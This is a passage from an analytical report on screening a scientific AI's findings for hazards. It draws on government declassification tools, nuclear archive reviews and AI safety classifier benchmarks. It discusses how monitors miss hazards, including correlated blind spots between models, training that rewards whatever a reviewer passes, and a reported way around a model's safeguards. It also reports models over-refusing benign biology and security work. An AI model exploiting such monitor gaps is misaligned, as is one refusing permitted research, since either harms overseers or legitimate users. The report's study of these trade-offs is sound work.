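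The nuclear weapons complex has used such software for a long time. Nextgov's *Weapons agency finds answers with topic maps* (2005) describes Ferret, a program that told authorized users whether draft emails contained classified information. In May 2024 the Energy Department briefed the Public Interest Declassification Board on a newer application, Advanced Computer Tools to Identify Classified Information, which uses AI to help people find information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) gives no accuracy figures for the application. The department would have good reason to keep them private, because a list of what the tool misses would help anyone trying to get a secret past it.

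Reviewing documents for nuclear information still depends heavily on people. A December 2025 law, codified as *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), requires the Department of Energy to check every document containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing it. The department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2026) lists subject areas and search terms to help human reviewers recognize nuclear information.

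Test results exist for a related tool, a classifier that looks for dangerous nuclear questions in conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic built it with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic reported that it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries with no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

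Those percentages imply that the test included few harmless prompts. If the classifier never flagged a harmless prompt, all of its errors were dangerous prompts that it missed. A 5.2% miss rate on dangerous prompts would then produce a 3.8% overall error rate only if about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. With so few, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 4% by the 3/n rule. FedScoop also notes that the system could flag innocent conversations.

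A finding would probably be harder to judge than a prompt. Someone asking how to build a bomb has to mention or describe the bomb, but a new result about how metals behave under extreme pressure might be useful to a weapons designer without mentioning weapons.

### Software that shows its reasons

The Defense Department has taken an approach closer to the one the Moynihan Commission preferred. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for intelligence and security agencies, has been testing tools that highlight passages for a reviewer and explain why. Its researchers object to using a single large model for the whole decision, because a reviewer can't see how the model reached an answer and the agency may have to replace the whole model if the answer is wrong. They would rather build a separate tool, either a small model or a search, for each reason the rules allow for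 keeping something secret.

In a demonstration on unclassified documents about the Vietnam War, one rule searched for Agent Orange or napalm, and another for references to neutral countries. When the reviewer moves the pointer over a highlighted passage, the software shows which rule it matched. More flexible searches find related words, so a search for "dying" also finds "died". If a rule catches too much, someone can edit it without changing the others.

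ARLIS would use these tools in sequence. Software would first look for existing secrecy markings, then for information that belongs to other agencies, including unmarked nuclear or intelligence material. It could then automatically apply the simplest rules, such as those that depend on a single word. A person would handle whatever requires an understanding of context, with the relevant passages already highlighted. ARLIS also proposed adding its tools to the State Department's model. When the model left a cable undecided, the tools would identify a possible reason for secrecy for the reviewer to check first.

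When a tool highlights passages that match its rules, a reviewer with a long queue may read only those passages and miss a secret that the rules don't cover. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to plant such secrets in documents and compare how many reviewers miss with and without the tool.

ARLIS had moved on to testing with real data by May 2025, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board. ARLIS also aims to use the tools for other kinds of review, including checks on what current and former officials want to publish. The CIA demonstrated several of its own declassification tools to the board that July. The board gives no error rates for any of these tools, so this approach can't yet be compared with the State Department's.

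### Turning guides into rules

Software can apply a classification guide only if the guide is machine-readable. Many guides are long documents written for people. In a machine-readable guide, each entry has separate fields for the subject, the level of secrecy, its duration and the reason for it, so a program can look up an entry or compare it with others.

The Air Force's Battering Ram project converts guides and policy documents into machine-readable form, detects contradictions between them, and generates rules, along with the evidence for each decision. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, merged 65 guides into one that staff can search online, resolving conflicts between them. The Department of Energy says all 128 of its guides were machine-readable by 2022.

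Finding contradictions between guides may be the most useful part of this work. If one guide lists a sensor's range as Secret and another lists it as unclassified, two careful people can reach opposite decisions, and a model trained on both will learn something in between. A program can compare every pair of entries in 65 guides, which no employee is likely to do by hand.

Converting a bad guide into software lets people apply its bad rules faster. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office inspected nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military technology. Eight were faulty. Two were unsigned or did not list the right official, two did not give a level of secrecy for each item, and one did not properly specify when the secrecy should end. A program could catch most of these faults by looking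 for empty fields.

The three guides that lacked specific reasons or firm instructions are a harder problem, because when the official never gave a reason, a program can only guess at one or send the question back to a person.

A further difficulty for hazard review is that a guide lists only known hazards. No guide written before July 2026 could have included the hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. An entry covering any practical attack on a signature scheme in use would have been broad enough, but a cryptographer would have to judge whether the attack was practical. Rules could work fairly well for findings that resemble known hazards, but a scientific AI is supposed to produce new findings, and those would still need an expert.

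### Experiments with published documents

Researchers outside the secrecy system usually work with documents that the government has already released. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained several models to predict whether a document had been Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. One problem was that old documents often contain their own classification markings, so a model can predict the right level from the marking alone. Poor scans also left errors in the text.

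The best model, a language model named DeBERTa, identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. Its macro F1 score was 0.75. An F1 score combines the share of a category's documents that the model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct, and the macro version gives each category equal weight, however rare it is. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents, so someone choosing a model by accuracy alone could easily have picked one that was worse at finding the most sensitive material.

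Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had limited training data and that the human labels were uncertain. They suggest giving future models the official classification guidelines to consult. This would help only where the guidelines are sound.

Slides from History Lab (2025), a project that has collected more than five million declassified documents, report 93% accuracy in predicting classification. How good that is depends on the share of test documents that were classified. It would be impressive if half were, but if only 3% were, a program that called every document unclassified would be 97% accurate.

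These experiments also share a bias, because they used only documents that the government eventually agreed to release and so left out the secrets it considers too dangerous to disclose. A hazard classifier trained on published science would likewise lack examples of the most harmful findings.

Newer language models can work from written instructions and a few examples, so they may need far fewer past decisions. PulseAugur's *Local LLM classifies sensitive government documents, matching commercial models* summarizes an experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The researchers asked it to find sentences that reveal an agency's internal deliberations, which US law lets agencies withhold from records requests. It performed best when they had it reason step by step and showed it examples based on earlier errors. It matched commercial models and improved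 on previous work, especially on a score that penalizes missed sentences more heavily than false alarms.

Running the model locally matters because an agency often can't send unreleased documents to an outside company. A custodian would have the same concern about sending out a possible hazard. A reader can usually recognize deliberation from the wording of a sentence, as when an official recommends one option over another. But the danger of a scientific result depends on facts outside the text, such as what an attacker already has and what steps remain. GPT-4.1's ratings of biology preprints were least consistent on this sort of question.

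### A small error rate and a large number of decisions

In April 2024, a panel at a New York conference on government secrecy discussed using AI to manage dangerous information. The panelists, who included Carmen Medina, a member of the Public Interest Declassification Board, agreed that AI would have a role in declassification but thought it would be hard to train a model on the subtleties of the decisions. They also worried that an adversary could hack such a system. One had heard of people using AI to fill in the blacked-out parts of released documents.

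An article in Lawfare explains how rival governments could use language models, which are good at predicting what text is likely to come next, to guess the words under a redaction. If they succeed often enough, some edited releases that reviewers consider safe will be unsafe. The same would apply to a scientific paper with one step of its method removed, particularly if another scientific AI could work out the missing step.

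The panel also warned that even a "six sigma" system could make thousands of declassification errors a year. In manufacturing, that term conventionally means 3.4 defects per million. The State Department's electronic archive takes in more than two million records a day, or about 730 million a year. Software that made one decision about each record with that accuracy would get about 2,500 wrong a year.

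The cable model is much less accurate than that. In the second round of checks, reviewers disagreed with about 0.5% of its clearances, or 5,000 per million. If that rate and the 80% saving held for all 450,000 cables it had reviewed by June 2024, it would have released about 1,800 that a reviewer would have kept secret. The panelists agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors, which seems reasonable for 25-year-old diplomatic cables. Errors would be much harder to accept for new findings, because one wrongly released method for spreading a pathogen could do more damage than all 1,800 cables.

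## When would automated review withhold too much, and when too little?

An error rate counts every mistake equally, so a custodian deciding how cautious an automated reviewer should be also has to consider how serious each error would be.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a finding is hazardous. Let H be the harm from releasing a hazardous finding and L the loss from withholding a harmless one. Releasing the finding has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. The custodian keeps the expected cost as low as possible by withholding the finding when

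p × H > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (L + H)

If releasing a hazardous finding is as bad as withholding a harmless one, the custodian should withhold any finding that is more than 50% likely to be hazardous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the custodian should withhold even a finding that is 98% likely to be harmless. A custodian who follows this rule in a dangerous field will withhold many harmless findings, so their number alone doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

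H and L both measure the difference between releasing a finding and withholding it. If another laboratory is about to publish the same result, releasing it adds little harm, so H is small. A hazardous finding may also have benefits, which the custodian should subtract from H.

Nobody can recall a published finding, but the custodian can release a withheld one later, which is a good reason to wait when more information is coming. If a harmless finding would be worth 100 units today and 95 in a year, withholding it for a year loses only five units. With H at 9,900 units, the threshold for withholding falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But this lower threshold makes sense only if somebody reviews the finding again in a year. If it joins a backlog that nobody clears, the loss is close to the full 100.

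Some losses from delay are also permanent. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, withholding it for two years would lead to about 2,000 preventable deaths. Research that leads to a treatment can look dangerous early on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

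Withholding a defense can also do harm. A US order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model, shortly after its June 2026 launch. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that cybersecurity experts thought the restriction could backfire because the same tools help both defenders and attackers.

### A classifier in front of 20 reviewers

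In the earlier example, 20 reviewers could read 200 findings a week. Suppose the custodian now has a classifier screen each finding, releases those it passes and sends those it flags to the reviewers. Assume that 0.1% of findings are hazardous, and that the classifier flags 95% of the hazardous findings and 3% of the rest. All three numbers are invented, although the first is close to the share of US patent applications that drew a secrecy order in 2024.

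On average, one of each week's 1,000 findings is hazardous. The classifier flags 95% of the hazardous findings and about 30 harmless ones a week, so the reviewers get about 31 findings and have time left over. It misses an average of 2.6 hazardous findings a year, far fewer than the 42 or so that the custodian would release if the reviewers chose what to read at random and nobody read the rest.

At 10,000 findings a week, the classifier flags about 309, which is more than the reviewers can read. Their backlog grows by 109 a week, and after a year a newly flagged finding waits about 28 weeks. The classifier also misses 26 hazards a year.

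The table below varies the assumptions. The last row uses results from *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), whose classifier for genetic sequences caught 72% of safe stand-ins for hazardous ones, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The test was small, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 89%.

| Assumptions | Flagged per week, of 1,000 | Missed per year | Flagged per week, of 10,000 | Missed per year |
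|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31 | 2.6 | 309 | 26 |
| Base rate 0.01% | 30 | 0.26 | 301 | 2.6 |
| Base rate 1% | 39 | 26 | 392 | 260 |
| False-positive rate 1% | 11 | 2.6 | 109 | 26 |
| False-positive rate 20% | 201 | 2.6 | 2,008 | 26 |
| Sensitivity 99% | 31 | 0.5 | 310 | 5.2 |
| Sensitivity 72%, false-positive rate 1.1% | 12 | 15 | 117 | 146 |

Whether the reviewers can keep up depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At 1,000 findings a week they can handle a rate of almost 20%, but at 10,000 it has to be below 1.9%. An overloaded custodian could lower the rate by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier would then miss more hazards. The custodian would be setting the threshold by the length of the queue, even though the harm from each kind of error had not changed.

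In every row, most of the flagged findings are harmless. With a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 95%, hazards would make up half of the flagged findings only if about 3% of all findings were hazardous. The number of missed hazards also grows in proportion to the volume in every row. Hiring more people to read the flagged findings doesn't reduce that number, because the missed hazards were never flagged.

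With the original assumptions, a flagged finding has about a 3% chance of being hazardous, and one that passes has about a 1 in 19,400 chance. Under the rule that weighs H against L, releasing the findings that pass is right only if H is less than about 19,400 times L. That is probably true of most software flaws. It may well be false for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, where a single release could kill millions. In such a field, a custodian who accepted the rule would not release anything based on this classifier alone.

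### How often do real safeguards block harmless work?

Nobody has measured a false-positive rate for hazard review of a scientific AI's findings. The closest evidence comes from safeguards on general AI models, which screen users' requests as well as the models' answers. A separate classifier may block a request, or the model itself may refuse.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in sets of three, and those in each set asked for the same kind of task but named different proteins. The benign version named an ordinary human protein, the borderline version named a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the dual-use version named a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. The table shows the share of attempts that each of six models refused.

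| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. It did not refuse more dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 had the false-positive rate assumed in the example and still refused most dual-use requests. But even the dual-use requests described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right.

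Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found much lower false-positive rates in *BioTIER*, which used a different set of questions. Most of the 52 models they tested answered more than 98% of 144 harmless biology questions. Models that refused more of the hazardous requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the requests it should have refused and 23.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to a dangerous subject. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the safeguard, and a scientific AI working mainly in virology would have a much higher rate than the same AI working on crystal structures.

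The trade-off can also change. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, it refused 73.5% of the hazardous requests, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless questions as before.

#### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered it instead. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the cost rule, in that it accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. Waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for users outside biology.

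Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is the share of all sessions in which a safeguard acted, rightly or wrongly, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate". If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifier stopped every one, it would trigger in only 4% of all sessions, but biologists would find the model useless for their work.

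In a small pseudonymous test from around the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the model's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions (36%). They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A classifier that blocked findings at the same overall rate would send the 20 reviewers about 360 of every 1,000.

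In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in its tests, so much of what the classifier had been blocking was material Anthropic later decided to allow. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Professional biologists are the people who would most resemble a scientific AI's users.

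Security specialists had similar complaints. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, which seemed to him "keyword based". SecurityBrief's practitioner found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the catalog numbers of known software flaws), often triggered them too. SC Media reported that users of Opus 4.7 had filed more than 30 complaints in April 2026, some about structural biology and security teaching material. People rarely complain when a safeguard doesn't block them, so complaints can show what kinds of work it blocks but not how often.

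### Why automated review withholds too much

Many safeguards seem to react to the subject of a request more than to its danger. Sharma and colleagues give the example of "anthrax" in historical epidemiology, a keyword match that doesn't indicate a hazard. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing 61 routine tasks from published biology with 46 fictional tasks that involved a real hazard. One of the routine tasks was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as people do when developing antivenom.

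Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the same surface wording triggered both. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model worked on the task. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. This is weak evidence that the model would have judged better, since it received only the tasks that the filter let through.

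The type of task can mislead a classifier as much as the subject. In Weidener and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models refused 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure. The difference makes some sense, because designing something is more useful to an attacker than describing it, but both sets of requests involved ordinary human proteins.

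Automated review would also withhold too much if the people who label the training examples mark every doubtful case as hazardous. The classifier will learn to withhold all such cases, and testing it against the same people's decisions won't reveal the mistake, as with the State Department's cables. Wintermute and colleagues took their routine tasks from published papers, so a safeguard that refuses those tasks is stricter than the journals that published the papers.

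Even careful people may struggle to choose a label. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the people Anthropic linked to this work were working scientists, and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Someone labeling their requests would have to decide whether to judge the work or the person. A hazard reviewer can judge the finding regardless of the author's intentions.

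Blame also pushes the threshold down. Suppose a hazardous release does 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal, so the right threshold is about 1%. If the custodian bears all the blame for a release but feels only a tenth of the loss from a refusal, the custodian's preferred threshold is about 0.1%. The scientists and patients who bear the rest of the loss have no say in where the threshold is set.

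Publicity can have this effect quickly. After outside researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. That may have been the right choice, but Anthropic could demonstrate its success in blocking the technique, while the time lost to false flags was spread across many users who each lost a little.

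### Why automated review withholds too little

#### Findings unlike the training examples

A classifier tends to be least reliable on findings unlike its training examples. Sharma and colleagues point out that new AI-generated protein designs and synthetic sequences can also fall outside rules based on known agents.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a loss of this kind on a different task. The researchers built a detector for false statements that two AI models had both accepted as true. Given one such statement and one true statement, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kinds of data it had trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

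If a hazard classifier were less accurate in a new field, its custodian might not notice. The classifier could detect 95% of the hazards in a test on past findings but miss much more than 5% of those in the new field.

#### Harmless results that are dangerous together

Two findings that are harmless separately can complete a dangerous method when someone combines them. A reviewer who reads one finding at a time has no reason to withhold either. At 1,000 findings a week, a year's output contains about 1.35 billion pairs. A hazard may also require three or more findings, or a finding and an old paper. Software could narrow the search to related findings, but it would still have to recognize which combinations are dangerous.

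The hazard of a finding depends on what is already public. Once the first part of a method is out, the custodian can stop people from combining the two parts only by withholding the second, however harmless it looks alone. The researcher who produced the second part would have good reason to think the decision unfair, and an honest explanation might reveal the connection between the two parts.

AI companies face a version of this problem with users' requests. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A custodian would need to keep its records much longer, because published findings stay available indefinitely.

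#### Shared blind spots

A custodian might add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the hazards, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the share that both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two reviewers with unrelated errors would both miss 0.5% of hazards. If the weaker reviewer missed every hazard that the better one missed, both would miss the same 5%, and adding the weaker reviewer would catch no more hazards than using the better one alone.

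Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. Suppose two hazard classifiers each missed 5% of hazards and their errors had the same correlation. At 1,000 findings a week, they would together miss about 0.75 hazards a year, compared with 2.6 for one classifier alone and 0.13 for two whose errors were unrelated. If the custodian sent reviewers everything that either classifier flagged, they would have up to 61 findings a week to read, which is still manageable.

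Choosing models from different developers may not help much. In tests of programs that read a model's internal activity, pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both programs accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of program, that rate rose slightly. Each reviewer's accuracy mattered more than pairing different families.

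Better models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these tests concerned hazards, but they suggest that a human reader provides a more independent check than another model does.

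BioTIER found a shared weakness in recognizing hazards. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous requests that the four strictest models let through. Those four were all Anthropic's, but the weakness extended across developers, so a panel of models from several companies would probably also have missed most of these questions.

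Automated review could miss more hazards when a model reviews output from another instance of itself. If Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI hasn't learned that a compound is toxic, its guardrail, a second instance of the same system, won't flag a recipe for it as hazardous.

Blind spots can also grow over time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who can write papers mainly to get them accepted, and reviewers who can either check carefully or rely on superficial signs of merit. Low-effort papers add to reviewers' workload, which makes shortcuts more attractive, and the shortcuts in turn give authors more reason to write such papers. Under some conditions the system gets stuck in this pattern, although careful audits can reverse it.

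Their model is about scientific quality, but a custodian could create the same problem by rewarding an AI for the number of findings it gets released. Training would then favor whatever the reviewer passes, including hazards the reviewer misses.

### What can an audit prove?

The custodian can easily estimate how many harmless findings the classifier flags, because reviewers read the flagged findings anyway. To find out how many hazards it misses, people have to read findings that it passed, and in an audit they read a random sample of these.

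The 3/n rule determines how many passed findings to check. If a share r of them is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of n contains no hazard is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 passed findings is hazardous therefore takes about 30,000 random checks that find no hazards.

At 1,000 findings a week, the 20 reviewers have time for 169 checks after reading the flagged findings, so the audit would take them more than three years. At 10,000 a week, they have no time for the audit.

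The classifier in the example meets the standard, but an audit would probably still find a hazard among the findings it passes. About 1 in 19,400 of those findings is hazardous, so a sample of 30,000 would contain about 1.5 hazards on average and would have a 79% chance of containing at least one. If the auditors found exactly one, the bound would weaken to about 4.7/n, and they would need about 47,000 checks in total to reach 1 in 10,000.

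A clean audit could also leave a hazard rate just under 1 in 10,000 undetected. At 10,000 findings a week, the classifier passes about 504,000 a year, so that rate would mean about 50 hazardous releases annually.

The 3/n rule requires independent checks, but many tests reuse similar cases. Ali and colleagues' system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but the plans came from only three templates. The false-refusal rate would be below about 1% if all 288 plans were independent, but it could be as high as 63% if each template counts as one independent case.

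The same caution applies to Weidener and colleagues' check on clearly harmful requests. Seven models refused in all 75 attempts, but these used only 15 different requests, each repeated five times. If each request is counted once, the result shows only that the models would refuse at least about 82% of such requests, rather than the 95% minimum suggested by counting all 75 attempts.

Auditors also have to recognize a hazard when they read one. If they notice only half of the hazards, the true rate could be twice the bound. They may notice more if they can see more than the finished paper. Liu and colleagues cite a test of AI research systems in which auditors detected hidden methodological problems with 54% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 82% with the system's working files as well.

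An audit also goes out of date. When Marshall and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 after some weeks, it refused 52% of the hazardous requests, down from 67%. A custodian can freeze its own classifier to prevent this, but the subjects the scientific AI studies could still shift during a three-year audit.

### Protecting what the custodian withholds

Effective review collects dangerous findings in one place. In the example, reviewers would confirm about 49 hazards in the first year at 1,000 findings a week. Someone searching all 52,000 findings would have to read about 1,000 to find each hazard, but someone who stole the withheld findings would have the hazards already separated from the rest.

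The classifier and its training examples need similar protection. A model trained to recognize hazards could also help a thief find the most dangerous papers in a large collection.

People who build tests for AI safeguards already withhold some of their test material. Wintermute and colleagues published two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the rest. Weidener and colleagues published only a hash of each of their 15 clearly harmful requests, so most outsiders can't judge whether the requests deserved a refusal.

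A custodian would face the same conflict, because auditors and appeal reviewers need to read withheld findings, and each additional reader could leak them. Anthropic logs all human access to the traffic it retains and deletes nearly all of it after 30 days. Deletion makes sense for old conversations, but if a custodian deleted a withheld finding, nobody could release it later if withholding it turned out to be a mistake or a defense became available. A custodian who kept the finding might have to guard something like a toxin recipe indefinitely.

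## Can the number of case-by-case decisions be reduced?

The calculations so far assume that every finding needs a separate decision. A custodian could instead decide on whole groups of findings, settle them automatically by a rule or a date, or have the AI produce fewer findings that need a decision. The US government has tried several of these shortcuts on its secret records.

### Reading a sample

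Archivists who release records in bulk survey a group of records to find out what it contains, instead of reading every page. They consider the group's age, its subject and how it was filed, then set aside the sensitive files and release the rest. The Moynihan Commission preferred the term "high-volume review" because people often assumed that bulk release meant no review.

In 1994 President Clinton ordered the release of millions of classified pages, some from as recently as the Vietnam War. The National Archives and the agencies excluded the most sensitive file groups and released 40 million pages for less than $400 per million, or under $16,000 in total. Some agencies said line-by-line review cost a dollar or more per page, which would have come to at least $40 million. In 1992 the Archives had put the cost of review by reliable sampling at about seven cents a page. When the commission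 reported in 1997, nothing indicated that the 1994 release had exposed anything that still needed protection.

That was weak evidence, because the Energy Department didn't start searching opened files for nuclear secrets until 1999. It looked for Restricted Data, which mostly concerns weapon design and production, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and mostly concerns the weapons' military use, such as how many there were and where.

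Congress had ordered the search in 1998, after agencies mistakenly released some nuclear information. The law, *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, became known with a later addition as the Kyl-Lott amendment. According to the text in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, an agency must check a record for nuclear information "on a page-by-page basis" before declassifying it. The only exception is for files the agency certifies as highly unlikely to contain any.

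John Carlin, who headed the National Archives, had "vehemently" opposed an earlier version, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Congress suspends President's declassification order*. He argued that most classified records contain no Restricted Data, that searching them all for misfiled documents would waste time, and that there was "no evidence" that declassification affected the spread of nuclear weapons.

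The first results supported Congress. The Department of Energy (1999) checked about 948,000 pages and found wrongly released documents totaling about 14,890 pages. In four of the five sets of files, at least some of the nuclear documents carried the correct markings, so anyone who had turned the pages would have seen them. The auditors stopped another 22,500 pages that were about to become public.

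The department had compelling evidence in only one case that someone had obtained and used the information, and that case concerned the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. This is only slightly reassuring, since a government that copied a bomb design from an archive would be unlikely to announce it. The department also pointed out that old designs are the most useful to a country building its first weapon, because they are simpler.

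Most opened files contained far fewer secrets. In December 1999 the Department of Energy reported only 25 documents with nuclear secrets in about 52 million pages. The table shows five later batches, including those described in the department's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001), the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) and Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006).

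| Source | Pages checked | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftergood | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| Department of Energy | 1.28 million | 574 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Department of Energy | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Department of Energy | 100 million | 840 | 1 in 119,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 2.5 million | 9 | 1 in 280,000 |

The rate of secret pages was more than 400 times higher in the worst batch than in the best, so the secrets were heavily clustered. Sampling finds such clusters fairly well. A random sample of 1,000 pages from the worst batch would have had about an 80% chance of including a secret page, and reviewers would then have known to read the rest. In the batch of 100 million, a sample of the same size would have had less than a 1% chance, and reviewers would probably have released all 840 secret pages.

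This limitation applies to any sample. If a batch contains one hazard, the chance of catching it equals the share of the batch that people read. If one of a week's 1,000 findings is hazardous, reviewers who read 200 at random will miss it 80% of the time. To be 95% sure of catching it, they would have to read 950. A small sample can show that hazards are rare, but most of them will be in the part that nobody read. That is acceptable if each miss does modest harm, but not if a single miss could start a pandemic, however rare hazards are on average.

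#### What it costs to read everything

*How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) reports that by August 2006 the Energy Department had spent nearly $22 million surveying 204 million opened pages and had withdrawn 6,640 of them, at a cost of $3,313 each. Reading every page was therefore worthwhile only if the average withdrawn page would have done more than $3,313 of harm. A page of weapon design could easily do that much. But most of the withdrawn pages held Formerly Restricted Data, and Burr thought better guidelines would have kept reviewers from withdrawing documents with little or no sensitivity.

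To secure the nine secret pages in the cleanest batch, the department also withdrew 2,100 harmless pages on the same seven reels of microfilm, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*.

The same calculation for the custodian gives a much higher cost per hazard. At four hours per finding and one hazard in 1,000, reviewers work 4,000 hours for each hazard they find, or about two years of one person's time. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, that is roughly $400,000, which would be well worth spending to catch a result that could help someone cause a pandemic but not to catch most software flaws. In the most dangerous fields, then, the obstacle to reading everything is the shortage of qualified people rather than the money.

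The page-by-page rule also held up records that had nothing to do with weapons. The National Declassification Center had assessed more than 275 million pages by the end of 2011, but only 120.6 million had passed its quality check, according to the National Archives' *National Declassification Center Issues Fourth Report* (2011). This was mainly because nobody had documented a nuclear review. The National Archives reported that in 2013 nearly 100 million pages still needed such a review, a certification or more paperwork.

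Agencies could have avoided much of this reading by certifying files as highly unlikely to contain nuclear data. They apparently certified very few, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013). An official who certifies a file saves other people work but takes the blame if a secret turns up. The rule was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026. A custodian who wants to release some findings in bulk should separate the dangerous fields from the start, so that one harmful release in virology doesn't force people to read every crystal structure.

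### Letting a category decide

A single rule can settle a whole class of findings. The best-known example is the "born classified" rule for nuclear information, described earlier. Energy Department officials told the Moynihan Commission that the Atomic Energy Act was the basis for 80% to 90% of their classification decisions. A custodian could adopt a similar rule, such as withholding any method that makes a listed pathogen spread more easily.

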